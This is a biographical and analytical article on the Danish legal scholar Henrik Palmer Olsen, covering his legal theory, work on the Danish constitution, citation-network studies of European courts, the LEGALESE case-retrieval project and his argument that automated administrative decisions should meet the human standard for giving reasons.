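# Henrik Palmer Olsen: from legal theory to research on AI and law

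## Legal education, early work and career in Copenhagen

Henrik Palmer Olsen (born 1966) is Professor of Jurisprudence at the University of Copenhagen. Jurisprudence is the theory of law, and covers what law is, what makes it valid and how legal reasoning works. Olsen built his career on those questions and on the Danish constitution. He now also heads the university's Legal AI Lab. *Henrik Palmer Olsen*, a speaker biography from the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, lists his research subjects as the use of AI in legal decision-making and the regulation of AI in Europe.

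Olsen's legal theory and his research on AI both bear on ordinary public administration. In an administrative decision, a public authority settles what a particular person may do, must do or will receive, for example by granting a building permit or refusing a disability pension. The authority usually has a duty to give reasons, which means telling the person which law and which facts the decision rests on. When software drafts the decision or recommends the outcome, officials need to know whether the text it produces can count as reasons, and that depends on what a legal reason is, a question for legal theorists. *Henrik Palmer Olsen*, a profile from the Paris Institute for Advanced Study, where he held a fellowship in 2023–24, also raises the political concern that, as algorithms take a larger part in public decisions, the rationale of those decisions changes, and so does the way citizens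 can hold the government to account for them.

### Degrees and university posts

Olsen received his cand.jur. in Copenhagen in 1993, according to his University of Copenhagen profile. The cand.jur. is the full Danish law degree, a master's-level qualification that normally takes about five years and opens the way to legal practice. In 1994 he received an MA from the University of Sheffield in Socio-Legal Studies, which examines law with the methods of the social sciences. He then returned to Copenhagen and completed a PhD in 1997 with a dissertation on *Law, Rationality and Morality*.

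Olsen received his dr.jur. in 2005 for a dissertation on the separation of powers. The dr.jur. is a Danish law degree that is older and rarer than the PhD and ranks above it. Scholars earn it, often well into their careers, by submitting a large dissertation (a *disputats*) and defending it in public against official opponents. Examiners expect a *disputats* to be long. When Nannestad (2005) was second opponent to one in political science, his first remark in *Anden officielle opposition* was that it was a good deal shorter than usual.

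By then he had taught constitutional law for eight years. He was a research assistant in 1996–97, a lecturer until 2000 and a senior lecturer from 2001, and he became Professor of Jurisprudence in 2007. He ran the faculty's PhD school from 2009 to 2013 and became Associate Dean for Research in 2014, with responsibility for all academic staff. In 2020 and 2021 he also led an evaluation of Norwegian legal research for Norway's research council. He had left the deanship by September 2023, when his Paris fellowship began.

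Co-founding iCourts in 2012 redirected Olsen's work more than any other appointment. iCourts is a centre of excellence for research on international courts at the Faculty of Law, and a basic grant from the Danish National Research Foundation frees its researchers from constant fundraising. According to *The citizen of the world from Varde*, a 2017 portrait in the university newspaper Uniavisen, Mikael Rask Madsen, a scholar trained in both law and sociology, had led the centre since 2012, with almost 30 employees of 15 or 16 nationalities. Paris IAS credits Olsen, as a co-founder and member of iCourts, with pioneering research in computational law, the computer-based study of courts.

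### Law and morality: the books with Stuart Toddington

Olsen wrote most of his early theory in English with Stuart Toddington, then a lecturer at the University of Central Lancashire. Their first book, *Law in its own right* (Olsen and Toddington, 1999), opens with a discussion of the obligation to obey and addresses an old dispute in jurisprudence. Legal positivists hold that a rule is law because of social facts, for example that a parliament passed it, whatever its moral quality. Natural lawyers hold that legal validity depends in some way on moral validity.

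Olsen and Toddington argue that leading legal positivists and natural lawyers have become so ambiguous about obligation that no significant difference remains between them. They call the remaining dispute a "phoney war". The difficulty can be reconstructed as follows. A positivist who says that a valid law really obliges people to obey has to explain where the obligation comes from, and the obvious sources are moral. A positivist who says that legal obligation is only a technical label, true within the system, avoids this problem but no longer explains why anyone should care about the label. Natural lawyers who concede that wicked statutes are still law, in some sense, move towards the same intermediate position.

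The book does not simply side with natural law. A chapter on the good sense of positivism discusses the autonomy of law, the idea that legal reasoning is distinct from politics and private morality. Another recasts legal theory in sociological terms and argues for the ideal type, Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that researchers compare with reality. Later chapters treat law as a social contract and reject as implausible the view that basic moral values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked because they have no common measure. The book discusses this view in connection with the natural law theorist John Finnis.

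A companion article, *Legal Idealism and the Autonomy of Law* (Olsen and Toddington 1999), gives the reasoning behind the sociology. Older theorists had described law as commands backed by threats, but the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart insisted on the "internal point of view" of people who use legal rules as reasons for what they do. The American theorist Lon Fuller then showed how hard it is to construct that view coherently. Olsen and Toddington conclude that even to describe law, a theorist must first model the practical point of having it, and that social scientists face the same problem with any institution. They therefore want jurisprudence to contribute to the method of the social sciences, whereas others treat it as an occasion for empirical side studies. They also prefer "focal" viewpoints, which pick out the central case of a practice, to the idea that law is whatever local convention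 makes it.

Hart's followers reply that an observer can report what participants take to be the point of their rules without endorsing it, much as an anthropologist can describe a ritual. This may not be enough when participants disagree about the point, as judges and citizens regularly do. The observer then has to choose whose account to treat as central, and Olsen and Toddington claim that this choice needs a theoretical justification.

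Olsen and Toddington's second book, *Architectures of justice* (2007), moved from rules to institutions. They argue that law consists of rules, decisions and a framework of institutions, and that people can live with a legal system and accept it only if that framework gives it the right structure. The opening chapter borrows Fuller's term "eunomics", the study of good order and workable social arrangements. In a later chapter, they argue that pluralist theory fails a pluralist society. In an endorsement that the publisher prints with the book, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword called it "legal idealism at its very best". Legal idealism is the position that law ultimately answers to moral reason. Brownsword has long defended this position himself, so his praise is better evidence of the book's school of thought than of its merit.

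### The Danish constitution and the European Union

Olsen's 2005 dissertation was about the separation of powers, which is set out in section 3 of the Danish constitution. According to Justitsministeriet's *Resumé af Henrik Hjort Elmquists afhandling*, a summary of a later doctoral work on government prerogatives, the section gives legislative power to the king (in practice the government) and parliament together, executive power to the king, and judicial power to the courts. The section looks exhaustive, but other provisions fill in its content. Danish scholars had doubted its foundations for decades. Alf Ross, the country's best-known legal philosopher, complained in the preface to *Statsretlige studier* (1959) that the framers had adopted Montesquieu's doctrine without deeper reflection, and that later lawyers had read it under the influence of a half-absolutist German tradition.

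Membership of the European Union strained the division of powers in a new way, because it moved some powers out of the country. Section 20 of the constitution allows parliament to delegate powers to international authorities, but only to an extent set by statute and only with a five-sixths majority. If a bill wins just an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that Denmark had joined the Maastricht Treaty, which created the Union, in line with the constitution. Harck and Olsen (1999), in *European Community—Maastricht Treaty—delegation of power to international organizations*, pointed out that under the ruling Danish courts may still review European decisions against the act by which Denmark joined. The European Court of Justice had held since 1964 that European law takes priority over national law, so the two courts each had grounds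 to regard themselves as the final authority. Harck and Olsen also note that several Danish scholars considered it a breakthrough that the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case at all, since the plaintiffs had no direct legal interest in it.

A second group of citizens sued over the Lisbon Treaty of 2007. They asked the Danish Supreme Court to make the prime minister and the foreign minister recognise that Denmark's accession was invalid because parliament had not followed section 20. The government replied that the treaty delegated no new powers of the relevant kind, so section 19, the ordinary treaty procedure with a simple majority, was enough. Krunke (2014), in *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*, points out that the two procedures involve parliament and the voters to different degrees, so the case concerned the separation of powers as well as relations with the EU.

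The plaintiffs lost on 20 February 2013. Olsen's comment, *The Danish Supreme Court's decision on the constitutionality of Denmark's ratification*, came out in the *Common Market Law Review* the same year. In Olsen's reading, the government won, but the Court confirmed, as it had in 1998, that it is the final arbiter of whether EU law is valid in Denmark. An opinion piece on the losing side, The Copenhagen Post's *Cheated out of our sovereignty* (2013), also noted this. It argued that the treaty's change of voting procedure broke the spirit of the constitution, if perhaps not its letter, but it also emphasized the Court's unusual warning that the government must prevent further losses of sovereignty unless it meets the conditions of section 20. Olsen later returned to the wider problem in *Legal Authority Beyond the State* (2018). Philosophie.ch's *Henrik Palmer Olsen* lists him and Patrick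 Capps as the book's editors.

### Alf Ross and Scandinavian legal realism

Ross (1899–1979) matters to Olsen both as a critic of the constitution and as the leading figure of Scandinavian legal realism. This movement holds that a science of law must study facts, including the fact that certain people experience certain rules as binding. Olsen was still lecturing on Ross in December 2023, in Paris. The lecture's abstract, *Alf Ross et le réalisme juridique scandinave* (Paris IAS, 2023), traces the movement to the moral nihilism of the Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström and concludes that for Ross law has no ultimate foundation.

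Olsen translated a 1936 article in which Ross attacked Hans Kelsen, the Austrian author of the "pure theory of law", and published a translator's commentary in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* in 2011. A French commentary, Olsen (2014), sets out the dispute. For Kelsen, a norm is valid when a higher norm authorises it, as the constitution authorises a statute and a statute authorises a regulation. Nothing stands above the constitution, so the legal scholar has to presuppose a "basic norm" that makes the whole chain valid. Kelsen accepted that people must generally follow a legal order for its norms to be valid, but denied that their following it makes the norms valid.

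Ross objects that a scholar cannot know which basic norm to presuppose without looking at which legal order a society's officials accept. Otherwise the basic norm might belong to an imaginary legal system. On Ross's view, validity consists in officials treating certain norms as valid and acting accordingly. Kelsen's standard reply was that sociologists of law must already have the concept of legal validity to know what to observe. Olsen thinks this reply fails against Ross, who denied that legal meaning exists apart from the people who hold it. A follower of Kelsen might still ask how the observer can identify officials without relying on the legal rules that appoint them, and Olsen's answer does not fully resolve this.

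He makes the same point against Hart, who held that every legal system has a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify the system's other rules, and that the existence of this rule is a question of fact. Olsen argues that, if so, it is arbitrary to stop after observing the practice, and that one should also ask what makes officials commit themselves to it and how its content changes. He sees the study of legal doctrine and the study of its social basis as temporary abstractions from a single subject, neither complete alone.

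This was an unfashionable cause. Olsen quotes the American philosopher Brian Leiter's view that Hart had destroyed the Scandinavian programme half a century earlier, and he concedes that an appendix to Ross's article has some of the weaknesses Hart found. Others have since defended Ross more strongly. *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge*, an article by the editor of a new English translation of Ross's main work, *On Law and Justice*, argues that Hart's critique "essentially misses the mark".

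Olsen rejects one part of Ross's work, the prediction theory, and was already disputing it in Danish journals by 2001. Under this theory, the statement "this rule is valid law" means that judges will in future feel bound by the rule and apply it. In *Prédiction et interprétation du droit*, Olsen (2014) argues that the theory conflicts with Ross's own account of what moves judges. Ross named three kinds of source: authoritative norms such as statutes; precedents, which are earlier decisions that courts treat as a guide, or as binding, in similar cases; and practical considerations of purpose and good sense, which he described as free, unfixed and often almost inarticulate. He refused to rank the three, and he held that the written sources draw their life and meaning from the practical considerations.

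Suppose a statute grants a supplement to pensioners who "live alone", and a pensioner has taken in a lodger. The wording does not settle whether the pensioner qualifies. To predict the ruling, a legal scholar has to work out which considerations the judges will find compelling. No document lists these considerations, so the scholar must formulate them, which Olsen thinks is possible only by engaging in the same reasoning as the judges. Interpretation therefore comes before prediction and cannot be a form of it. Ross partly conceded this when he wrote that statements about interpretation blend into legal policy, meaning views about how judges ought to read the law.

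Scholars must therefore either keep to statements nobody disputes, which are of little practical use, or defend a best interpretation that others will contest. Olsen proposes a general theory of fundamental legal principles as a remedy, and he mentions the work of Ronald Dworkin, a prominent critic of positivism, as a possible attempt at such a theory. This position is closer to his books with Toddington than to Ross's scepticism about values. He still agrees with Ross that lawyers should study law as a social practice, but he does not expect this to spare them from arguing about what the law means.

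The objection is convincing against Ross, who wanted predictions to serve as statements of what the law is. It is less convincing against someone who only wants to forecast rulings, because they could extrapolate from the pattern of past rulings, without asking what any statute means, and still be right fairly often about the next one.

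## Studying court decisions as data

Olsen's French article on Ross and prediction came out in 2014, and in December of that year he began leading a project that looked for patterns in thousands of past judgments. iCourts, then two years old, studied international courts that had produced more case law than any scholar could read. According to the project's web page, the University of Copenhagen's *From Dogma to Data*, legal scholars therefore based their descriptions of the law on a subjective choice of cases. The project tried instead to analyse every ruling a court had made.

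The Independent Research Fund Denmark funded From Dogma to Data, which ran until November 2017. Olsen first planned to cover the European Court of Human Rights, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). He dropped the WTO body when a Swiss research fund paid for a similar project in Geneva. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Results*, the project also gave up on automatic summarization early, because the judgments were too complex for the best software of the time. Language models now routinely summarize legal texts. Network analysis worked much better, and most of Olsen's publications on case law in these years rely on it.

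### How a citation network works

To build a citation network, researchers download all the judgments of a court. A program searches each text for references to earlier judgments and matches each reference to the right case. Every judgment becomes a point (a "node") in the network, and every reference becomes an arrow from the later judgment to the earlier one.

The simplest measure of a judgment's importance is its in-degree, the number of judgments that cite it. Suppose three judgments cite case A and three others cite case B, so both have an in-degree of three. If courts never cite the first three judgments but constantly cite the other three, B is probably the more important precedent. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, accounts for this by giving more weight to citations from judgments that are themselves well cited. A related method, by the computer scientist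 Jon Kleinberg, gives each judgment two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the judgments that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the judgments it cites. The computer starts with equal scores and repeats the two sums, rescaling each time, until the scores settle. A judgment with a high hub score cites many leading cases, so it is a good place to start reading.

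For a lawyer, the result is a list of the precedents that the court itself relies on most. In *Citing Case Law*, Frese and Olsen made such a list for Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination, and compared it with the cases in German, French and British textbooks. A network can also help show what a judgment is about. In *Identification of Case Content with Quantitative Network Analysis*, Christensen, Olsen and Tarissan point out that the keywords in the human rights court's database mostly repeat phrases from the Convention, and they propose a network method that needs no manual labelling.

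An arrow in a citation network records only that one judgment mentions another. The court may be following the earlier case, explaining why it does not apply, or repeating a stock formula. Older judgments have also had more time to collect citations, and a principle can become so settled that courts stop citing anything for it. Even in a perfect network, a citation count could not settle whether a court ought to follow a precedent, which is what a lawyer wants to know. This limitation is close to Olsen's own objection to Ross. *Network Analysis and Legal Scholarship*, an essay on the method's uses and critics, traces some of the misunderstanding between lawyers and social scientists to the lawyers' normative focus.

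### Words and citations in two European courts

In *Can Quantitative Methods Complement Doctrinal Legal Studies?*, Šadl and Olsen (2017) argue that lawyers can use quantitative methods without giving up close reading. They combine citation networks with corpus linguistics, the statistical study of word use in large collections of text.

Šadl and Olsen's first example is the word "effectiveness" in the judgments of the CJEU. EU lawyers mostly know it from the argument that national courts must give European law real effect. Šadl and Olsen took every paragraph that contains the word, mapped the citations, and labelled the cases whose paragraphs were cited more than seven times. They then listed the word's collocates, the words that tend to occur near it, for each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s, and found more than 2,400 in the last decade alone. To separate real associations from chance,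 they used a t-score, which is roughly the number of times two words occur together minus the number expected by chance, divided by the square root of the observed number. If two words occur together 25 times and chance predicts 5, the score is (25 − 5)/√25 = 4.

The collocates that Šadl and Olsen single out include "fiscal" and "supervision", which point to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). In that case, the Court accepted that a member state may restrict trade to keep its tax supervision effective. Effectiveness here protects the state's powers, which is nearly the opposite of its familiar use. Other collocates, such as "evasion" and "VAT", lead to *Halifax* (2006), a judgment on abusive tax arrangements. To place such cases in the wider case law, they used the Louvain method, which sorts judgments into groups so that more citations fall within the groups than chance would predict.

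The second example traces how later cases cite one judgment. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with, among other things, an unmarried mother's right to leave property to her daughter. Šadl and Olsen drew the network of later cases that cite *Marckx*, directly or through another case, as it stood 10, 20 and 34 years after the judgment. The later judgments they discuss include disputes over welfare benefits and pensions, which have little to do with family inheritance.

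Other scholars can rerun this analysis to check it, which is harder to do with a textbook author's selection of cases. But Šadl and Olsen still had to choose the word and the starting judgment, and they interpreted the results as lawyers. They also did not test whether colleagues without the software would have missed these findings. The study therefore supports the modest claim in its title, that the methods can complement legal scholarship.

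### Predicting what a court will cite

Mones, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of network effects and predictability in the judicial system*, went from description to prediction. They tried to predict which earlier judgments the CJEU would cite, not who would win a case. Olsen helped write the paper, while Enys Mones, Piotr Sapieżyński and Sune Lehmann designed the research.

Their data cover citations from 1955 to 2014. Since the Court had no standard way of citing its own decisions until the late 1970s, they started with the network as it stood in 1978. They also kept only its largest connected part, which in the full data contains 8,574 judgments, or 89% of the total. For each possible citation, they computed six quantities:

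- text similarity by TF-IDF, a formula that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so that two judgments sharing rare words count as similar;
- the number of years between the two judgments;
- preferential attachment, the product of the two judgments' citation counts, because famous cases tend to attract more citations;
- common neighbours, the number of cases that both judgments cite;
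- the Adamic–Adar index, a similar count in which a shared case matters more if few other judgments are linked to it;
- common referrers, which measures whether judgments with similar citations to the first one also cite the second.

The researchers then removed one citation from a judgment and kept the rest. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, scored the removed case and ranked it against all the cases the judgment did not cite. A rank of 1 was the best possible result. The researchers repeated this for every citation in the judgment and took the median rank.

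For 95% of the judgments, the median rank was below 292, and for 99% it was below 1,335. With thousands of candidates, this is far better than chance, but at the upper end of that range a lawyer would still have a long list to read. The test is also easier than predicting the citations of a case still before the Court, because the program already has the judgment's other citations, and some of the six quantities use citations that the judgment received later.

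As the network grew, the three measures based on shared citations became better predictors, while text similarity and preferential attachment became worse. The age gap never predicted citations much better than chance. Mones and colleagues conclude that the Court's citations have become more predictable, and that this is not a trivial effect of having more cases. They connect the change with the citation culture inside the Court. The case law may have become more consistent, or the people who draft judgments may increasingly copy strings of references from earlier ones, which would produce the same pattern.

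The program mistakenly recommended one trademark case for citation in another, although the first concerned appeal procedure and the second concerned trademark law itself. It also missed a citation to a case from a different field that the Court had used for a general principle about the burden of proof. Both errors involve the legal point for which a judge cites a case, which none of the six quantities represents directly.

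Mones and colleagues suggest that a similar program could recommend precedents to lawyers and public authorities, but they warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much. If judges cite the cases the program recommends, those citations enter the network and the same cases then rank higher. New judgments would rank low because nobody has cited them yet, so the researchers propose giving recent cases extra visibility.

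### Citation evidence in the Danish Supreme Court

Paris IAS credits Olsen with helping to bring computational methods into active litigation before the Danish Supreme Court. On the results page of the From Dogma to Data project, the University of Copenhagen reports that the project worked with a large Danish law firm and that its research supported arguments in two cases the Supreme Court has since decided. The university says these arguments "could not have been made in the same way" without the research. Neither page names the cases or reports how the judges assessed the evidence. At most, this shows that practising lawyers thought the method worth using in court.

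### LEGALESE: finding earlier decisions for caseworkers

Olsen's next large project, LEGALESE (2020–2024), was meant for public authorities. It was about legal information retrieval, the use of computers to find statutes and earlier decisions relevant to a case. Its test site was Ankestyrelsen, the national board that hears appeals against municipal decisions on social benefits. In *Henrik Palmer Olsen, from iCourts, at the forefront* (2020), the Danish National Research Foundation announced a grant of 7.5 million kroner from Innovation Fund Denmark for a three-year project.

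The announcement names Schultz as the company partner. The University of Copenhagen's project page, *LEGALESE*, instead lists KMD, a Danish IT company, and gives a four-year period. KMD also supplied the software for the tests, so it had taken over the commercial role by then. Neither page explains the change.

*Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller*, the project's own account of its experience, describes the problem of finding similar earlier decisions. A family with a severely disabled child can ask the municipality to cover a parent's lost earnings or "necessary" extra costs, which range from therapy and special food to furniture and transport. If the municipality refuses, the family can appeal to Ankestyrelsen, which decides around 800 cases about extra costs each year. A caseworker who can see how Ankestyrelsen treated similar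 families can more easily treat a new family equally, and new employees can learn Ankestyrelsen's practice faster.

In the lecture slides *NLP in legal information retrieval and decision support*, Olsen (2022) explains that caseworkers had searched using memory, keywords and a few well-known cases. With a language model, the computer would instead compare a new case with all the old ones and rank them by similarity. LEGALESE used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that the university's computer scientists adapted to legal text. The model turns a document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content should get similar vectors.

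Long documents were a problem from the start. Models like BERT compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every other token, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. According to the project page, the models of the time worked well only up to 4,096 tokens, around 3,000 English words, and many legal texts are much longer. Researchers could compare each token only with its neighbours, or split the text and combine the results. The grant also supported Ilias Chalkidis, a co-author of *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022).

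The team tested its system in three rounds. In the first, the team gave each of about 10,000 decided cases a vector based on four documents: the municipality's decision, the citizen's complaint, the municipality's reassessment and the board's ruling. New cases had only the first three documents. Four caseworkers tried the system on 60 cases and found the matches more or less arbitrary.

For the second round, the team replaced BERT, a neural network, with TF-IDF, a simpler method based on word counts, and Olsen and an Ankestyrelsen employee went through the word list by hand. The team also removed the complaints, which ranged from a few lines by a parent to 20 pages by a lawyer, and the reassessments that answered them. After another 60 cases, the caseworkers saw a clear improvement, but good matches came mostly in easy cases, where the caseworkers needed little help. Because the team changed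 the method and the documents at the same time, it is unclear which change helped.

In the last round, the team went back to a language model. The researchers suspected that BERT had learned the vocabulary of EU law from its training texts but not the ordinary Danish caseworkers use to describe a family's daily life. They therefore chose a model that handled general Danish better, and compared new cases only with the board's own rulings.

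Sebastian Felix Schwemer, a specialist in information law, led a separate part of the project on bias. He studied what data protection law, the EU's non-discrimination directives and the then-proposed AI Act require of such a search system. The original plan was to train the search to balance accuracy against impartiality on age, gender, location and income. In the first round, caseworkers noticed that the matches often came from the same municipality, so the team used software to remove place names from the old cases. According to the account, this does not remove every possible bias, since a municipality's standard phrases, for instance, could still identify it.

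The project also specified that the system should not decide cases and that caseworkers should not be asked to justify using or ignoring a match. Nobody could explain exactly why BERT had matched two cases, but a caseworker could read the old decision and judge whether its reasoning applied. Olsen took up the question of whether officials may go further and use such matches to draft decisions in his work on explanation.

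LEGALESE produced a self-updating database of the board's decisions, a version of KMD's software that showed matches for an open case, and a publicly available Danish legal language model. It also found that language models performed worst on complex cases. An expense that is ordinary for one family can be a necessary result of disability for another, even when the two cases are worded similarly.

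Current language models no longer have the old length limit and can read a long case file together with several earlier decisions. A caseworker can ask for a comparison on a specific legal point, which was impossible with a single similarity score. Search remains useful because whole archives are still too large or too expensive to feed into a model each time. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested search on Danish legal passages that make sense only together with another passage they refer to. They had a language model add a short explanation to each passage before the search. In the best setup, the right passage was among the first ten results for 55% of the questions.

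This does not measure how well LEGALESE would work today. Jalocha and Michelsen searched legislation, not earlier decisions, and filtered out questions that an ordinary search could answer. They trace most of the remaining errors to the model that wrote the explanations, so a better model might improve the results without changing the search.

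## The argument about explanation with Slosser and Hildebrandt

LEGALESE only found old decisions for caseworkers to read. In 2019, a year before it began, Olsen and three colleagues argued that software could also draft new decisions, even if nobody could explain how it produced the text. They were writing about automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to prepare, recommend or make decisions, with or without a human taking part. They thought a public authority owes the citizen the same explanation whether a person or a program wrote the first draft.

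Jacob Livingston Slosser was a Carlsberg postdoctoral fellow at iCourts with his own project on code, law and language. Thomas Hildebrandt, a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen, brought expertise in software engineering. He also worked on the research project EcoKnow, and its material from real casework inspired the group's main example. Cornelius Wiesener, another postdoctoral fellow in law, co-wrote the working paper *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019), which compares the law of several countries at length.

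Olsen and Hildebrandt did this work under a grant from Independent Research Fund Denmark for PACTA, a project Olsen led from 2019 to 2022. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Public Administration and Computational Transparency in Algorithms*, the project studied how authorities could adopt ADM without undermining the legality of their decisions or losing public trust. It covered welfare, policing and general administrative law. The team also aimed to find out where Danish authorities already used ADM, since there was little or no research on this.

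### Parent A

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt published the final version of the argument as a book chapter, *What's in the Box?* (2021). Its example is "Parent A", who cares for an ill child at home and asks the municipality to compensate for lost earnings. Under the Danish Act on Social Services, a parent can receive compensation if the child has a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The child's condition must also make care at home necessary, and it must make most sense for a parent to provide that care. The municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious in the statute's sense.

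A legal explanation of the refusal would name the provision, state the important facts and show how the municipality connected the two. It might compare the child's illness with a list of qualifying diagnoses and explain the difference. Parent A would then know what to dispute, and could send in a specialist's statement or argue on appeal that the municipality read "serious" too narrowly.

A causal explanation would instead describe the process, in a brain or a computer, that produced the refusal. For a caseworker, this might be the activity of nerve cells or a biography covering education and training. For a neural network, it would be the numerical weights that turn the case file into an output. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt call such explanations insufficient and superfluous. Even a complete and accurate one would not show why the law supports the refusal, unless programmers had written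 the legal reasoning into the code. They also see no reason to require a mathematical explanation of the program, since nobody requires a neurological explanation of a caseworker's decision.

In the working paper, Olsen and colleagues compare the official to a translator who revises a draft from Google Translate. Google keeps its algorithm secret, but that does not make the finished translation any worse. The comparison works because a reader who knows both languages can check a translation against the original. A statement of reasons is harder to check this way if it is also supposed to report why the authority decided as it did.

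In the chapter, Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt take seriously the common fears about ADM: that nobody will be responsible for the decision, that citizens will be reduced to data, and that bad data will lead to discrimination. But they prefer enforceable administrative law to more ethical guidelines, a literature they regard as overcrowded. If the ordinary duty to give reasons applies, the authority remains fully responsible however it produced the decision, and citizens can question the decision in everyday language.

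### The human standard in European law

Section 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act requires an authority giving reasons for a decision to cite the specific provisions it applied, state the main considerations behind any use of discretion, and give the facts that had considerable influence on the outcome. The authority may use standard phrases, but it must connect them to the case.

Germany also has a general duty to give reasons. France and the United Kingdom have no such general duty, but their statutes and case law require reasons for many decisions. EU law requires EU institutions to state the considerations of fact and law that determined a decision. The working paper also cites *Hentrich v. France* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights found an authority's reasons "too summary and general" for the applicant to mount a reasoned challenge. In several of these systems,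 authorities with more discretion must explain their decisions more thoroughly.

None of these rules requires a complete account of how the decision-maker works internally. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt conclude that ADM should meet the existing standard for humans, and that lawmakers should not add a separate one for machines. They summarize this as "no more, no less" in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, a later post on Verfassungsblog (2022).

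The comparison supports the claim about inner workings better than the claim that machines need no rules of their own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Olsen and colleagues report in the working paper that Germany excludes full automation where an authority has discretion. French authorities must tell people when an algorithm contributed to an individual decision and, on request, describe its rules and main characteristics. From July 2020, a fully automated decision could be invalidated if the authority failed to do this. The chapter's shorter account of French and German law leaves these rules out. They do not require anyone to publish a network's weights, but they show that legislators already thought the ordinary duty to give reasons was not enough for machines.

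It also matters whether the human standard means what the law requires or what officials usually write. On Verfassungsblog, the three describe a typical refusal as boilerplate stating that the applicant did not meet the criteria "or some similarly vague language". The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman has criticised refusals of roughly this kind. In one case in the working paper, an authority refused a couple artificial insemination without mentioning their cerebral palsy or how it might affect their ability to care for a child. In another, a municipality stopped a man's sickness payments, citing a new medical statement without explaining how it differed from the old one.

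A program that learns from past decisions will learn these habits too. Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt concede that their approach may entrench authorities' reluctance to go into detail. A legal standard can prevent this only if someone removes poorly reasoned decisions from the training data or corrects the drafts.

### Two ways to use machine drafts

A program trained only on past decisions also cannot keep up with changes in practice. Caseworkers notice new policies, tighter budgets and social change, so practice can develop under an unchanged statute. If officials barely edit the program's drafts and add the results to its training data, it learns from its own output, and if they stop training it, it becomes steadily more out of date. Doctors might, for instance, begin to diagnose a child's condition differently while the program continues to draft refusals based on the old diagnoses.

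The chapter's first remedy is to divide cases at random between a program and human caseworkers, who draft the decisions. A senior civil servant finalises and signs every decision, and the program then learns from the final versions. In the working paper, Olsen and colleagues suggest giving 80% of cases to the program and 20% to humans. The program would therefore continue to learn from some decisions that humans wrote from scratch, including those that respond to new diagnoses. Because chance alone decides which cases go where, the authority could also compare refusal rates in the two groups.

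Their other proposal is the administrative Turing test. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine in separate rooms. If the judge could not tell which answers came from the machine, the machine would count as able to think. In the administrative version, a caseworker and a program each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official receives both drafts without knowing which one the program wrote. The official chooses the draft that is more convincing on the law and explains the decision better to the citizen, then finalises it. The final decision goes into the program's training data. A fixed format for drafts would make it harder to recognise the program by its style.

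However, the chapter describes the test in two ways. In the introduction, an authority may use algorithmic decisions only when a human "cannot immediately tell the difference" between them and human ones. In the detailed proposal, the official picks the better draft without having to guess who wrote it. The two versions can give opposite results. A program that cites every relevant provision might be recognizable by its thoroughness and still write the better draft. Another might be indistinguishable from a hurried caseworker because its reasons are equally thin. Choosing the better draft is closer to the legal purpose, especially now that language models write fluent official prose. Neither version sets a pass mark, such as how often the program's draft must be chosen and over how many cases.

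The working paper suggests testing perhaps 10% of cases, while the chapter gives no figure. The share matters because every tested case still needs a human draft. An office with 800 cases a year would write 80 drafts by hand at 10%, but if it tested every case, it would write all 800 and save no drafting time.

The blind comparison should reduce automation bias, since an official cannot defer to the computer without knowing which draft it wrote. The split caseload lacks this protection because the official sees only one draft per case. On Verfassungsblog, the three limit their model to fields with many similar cases and a written record of past practice, and they doubt that explanation works the same way in harder cases. They also expect some citizens to accept a standard phrase from a human but not from a machine.

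No trial of the administrative Turing test appears to have been published. The chapter presents the test as an idea that could be developed into a proof of concept. Slosser and Olsen cited the chapter when they returned to the subject in 2025, but they reported no results. It is therefore unknown whether officials would reliably pick the better-reasoned draft.

### Sarid and Ben-Zvi's objection

The comparison between brains and computers is now called the universal inscrutability argument: human brains are as opaque as AI systems, so AI decisions need only meet the standard of explanation already set for humans. Eden Sarid of Essex Law School and Omri Ben-Zvi of the Hebrew University criticised this argument in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023). They attribute it to other scholars and do not discuss Olsen's chapter, but their criticism applies to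 much of the chapter.

They agree that nobody can fully trace a decision through a human brain, and that this does not matter because facts about neurons cannot justify a decision. They disagree with Olsen about what the law requires instead. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, which actually supports an action, from a motivating reason, which a person believes supports it and acts on. Neither kind of reason is a description of the person's brain. Suppose a lactose-intolerant woman refuses cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. She has a motivating reason to refuse it but, as far as milk is concerned, no normative one.

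According to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, administrative law examines motivating reasons, the considerations that actually convinced the authority at the time. People can usually report these when asked, and others can criticise the answer, so humans are not black boxes in this respect. People sometimes lie or deceive themselves, but this does not make human reasoning incomprehensible in general, and courts can look behind the official record when they find strong signs of bad faith. An inscrutable algorithm provides a prediction but no motivating reasons to examine.

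Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that putting a human in charge does not solve this, because the official must then justify relying on a prediction that she does not understand. When the state cannot tell people why it used its power against them, it treats them less fully as rational agents, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi call a "normative cost". They do not rule out the use of such algorithms by authorities, because greater accuracy or speed may sometimes outweigh it.

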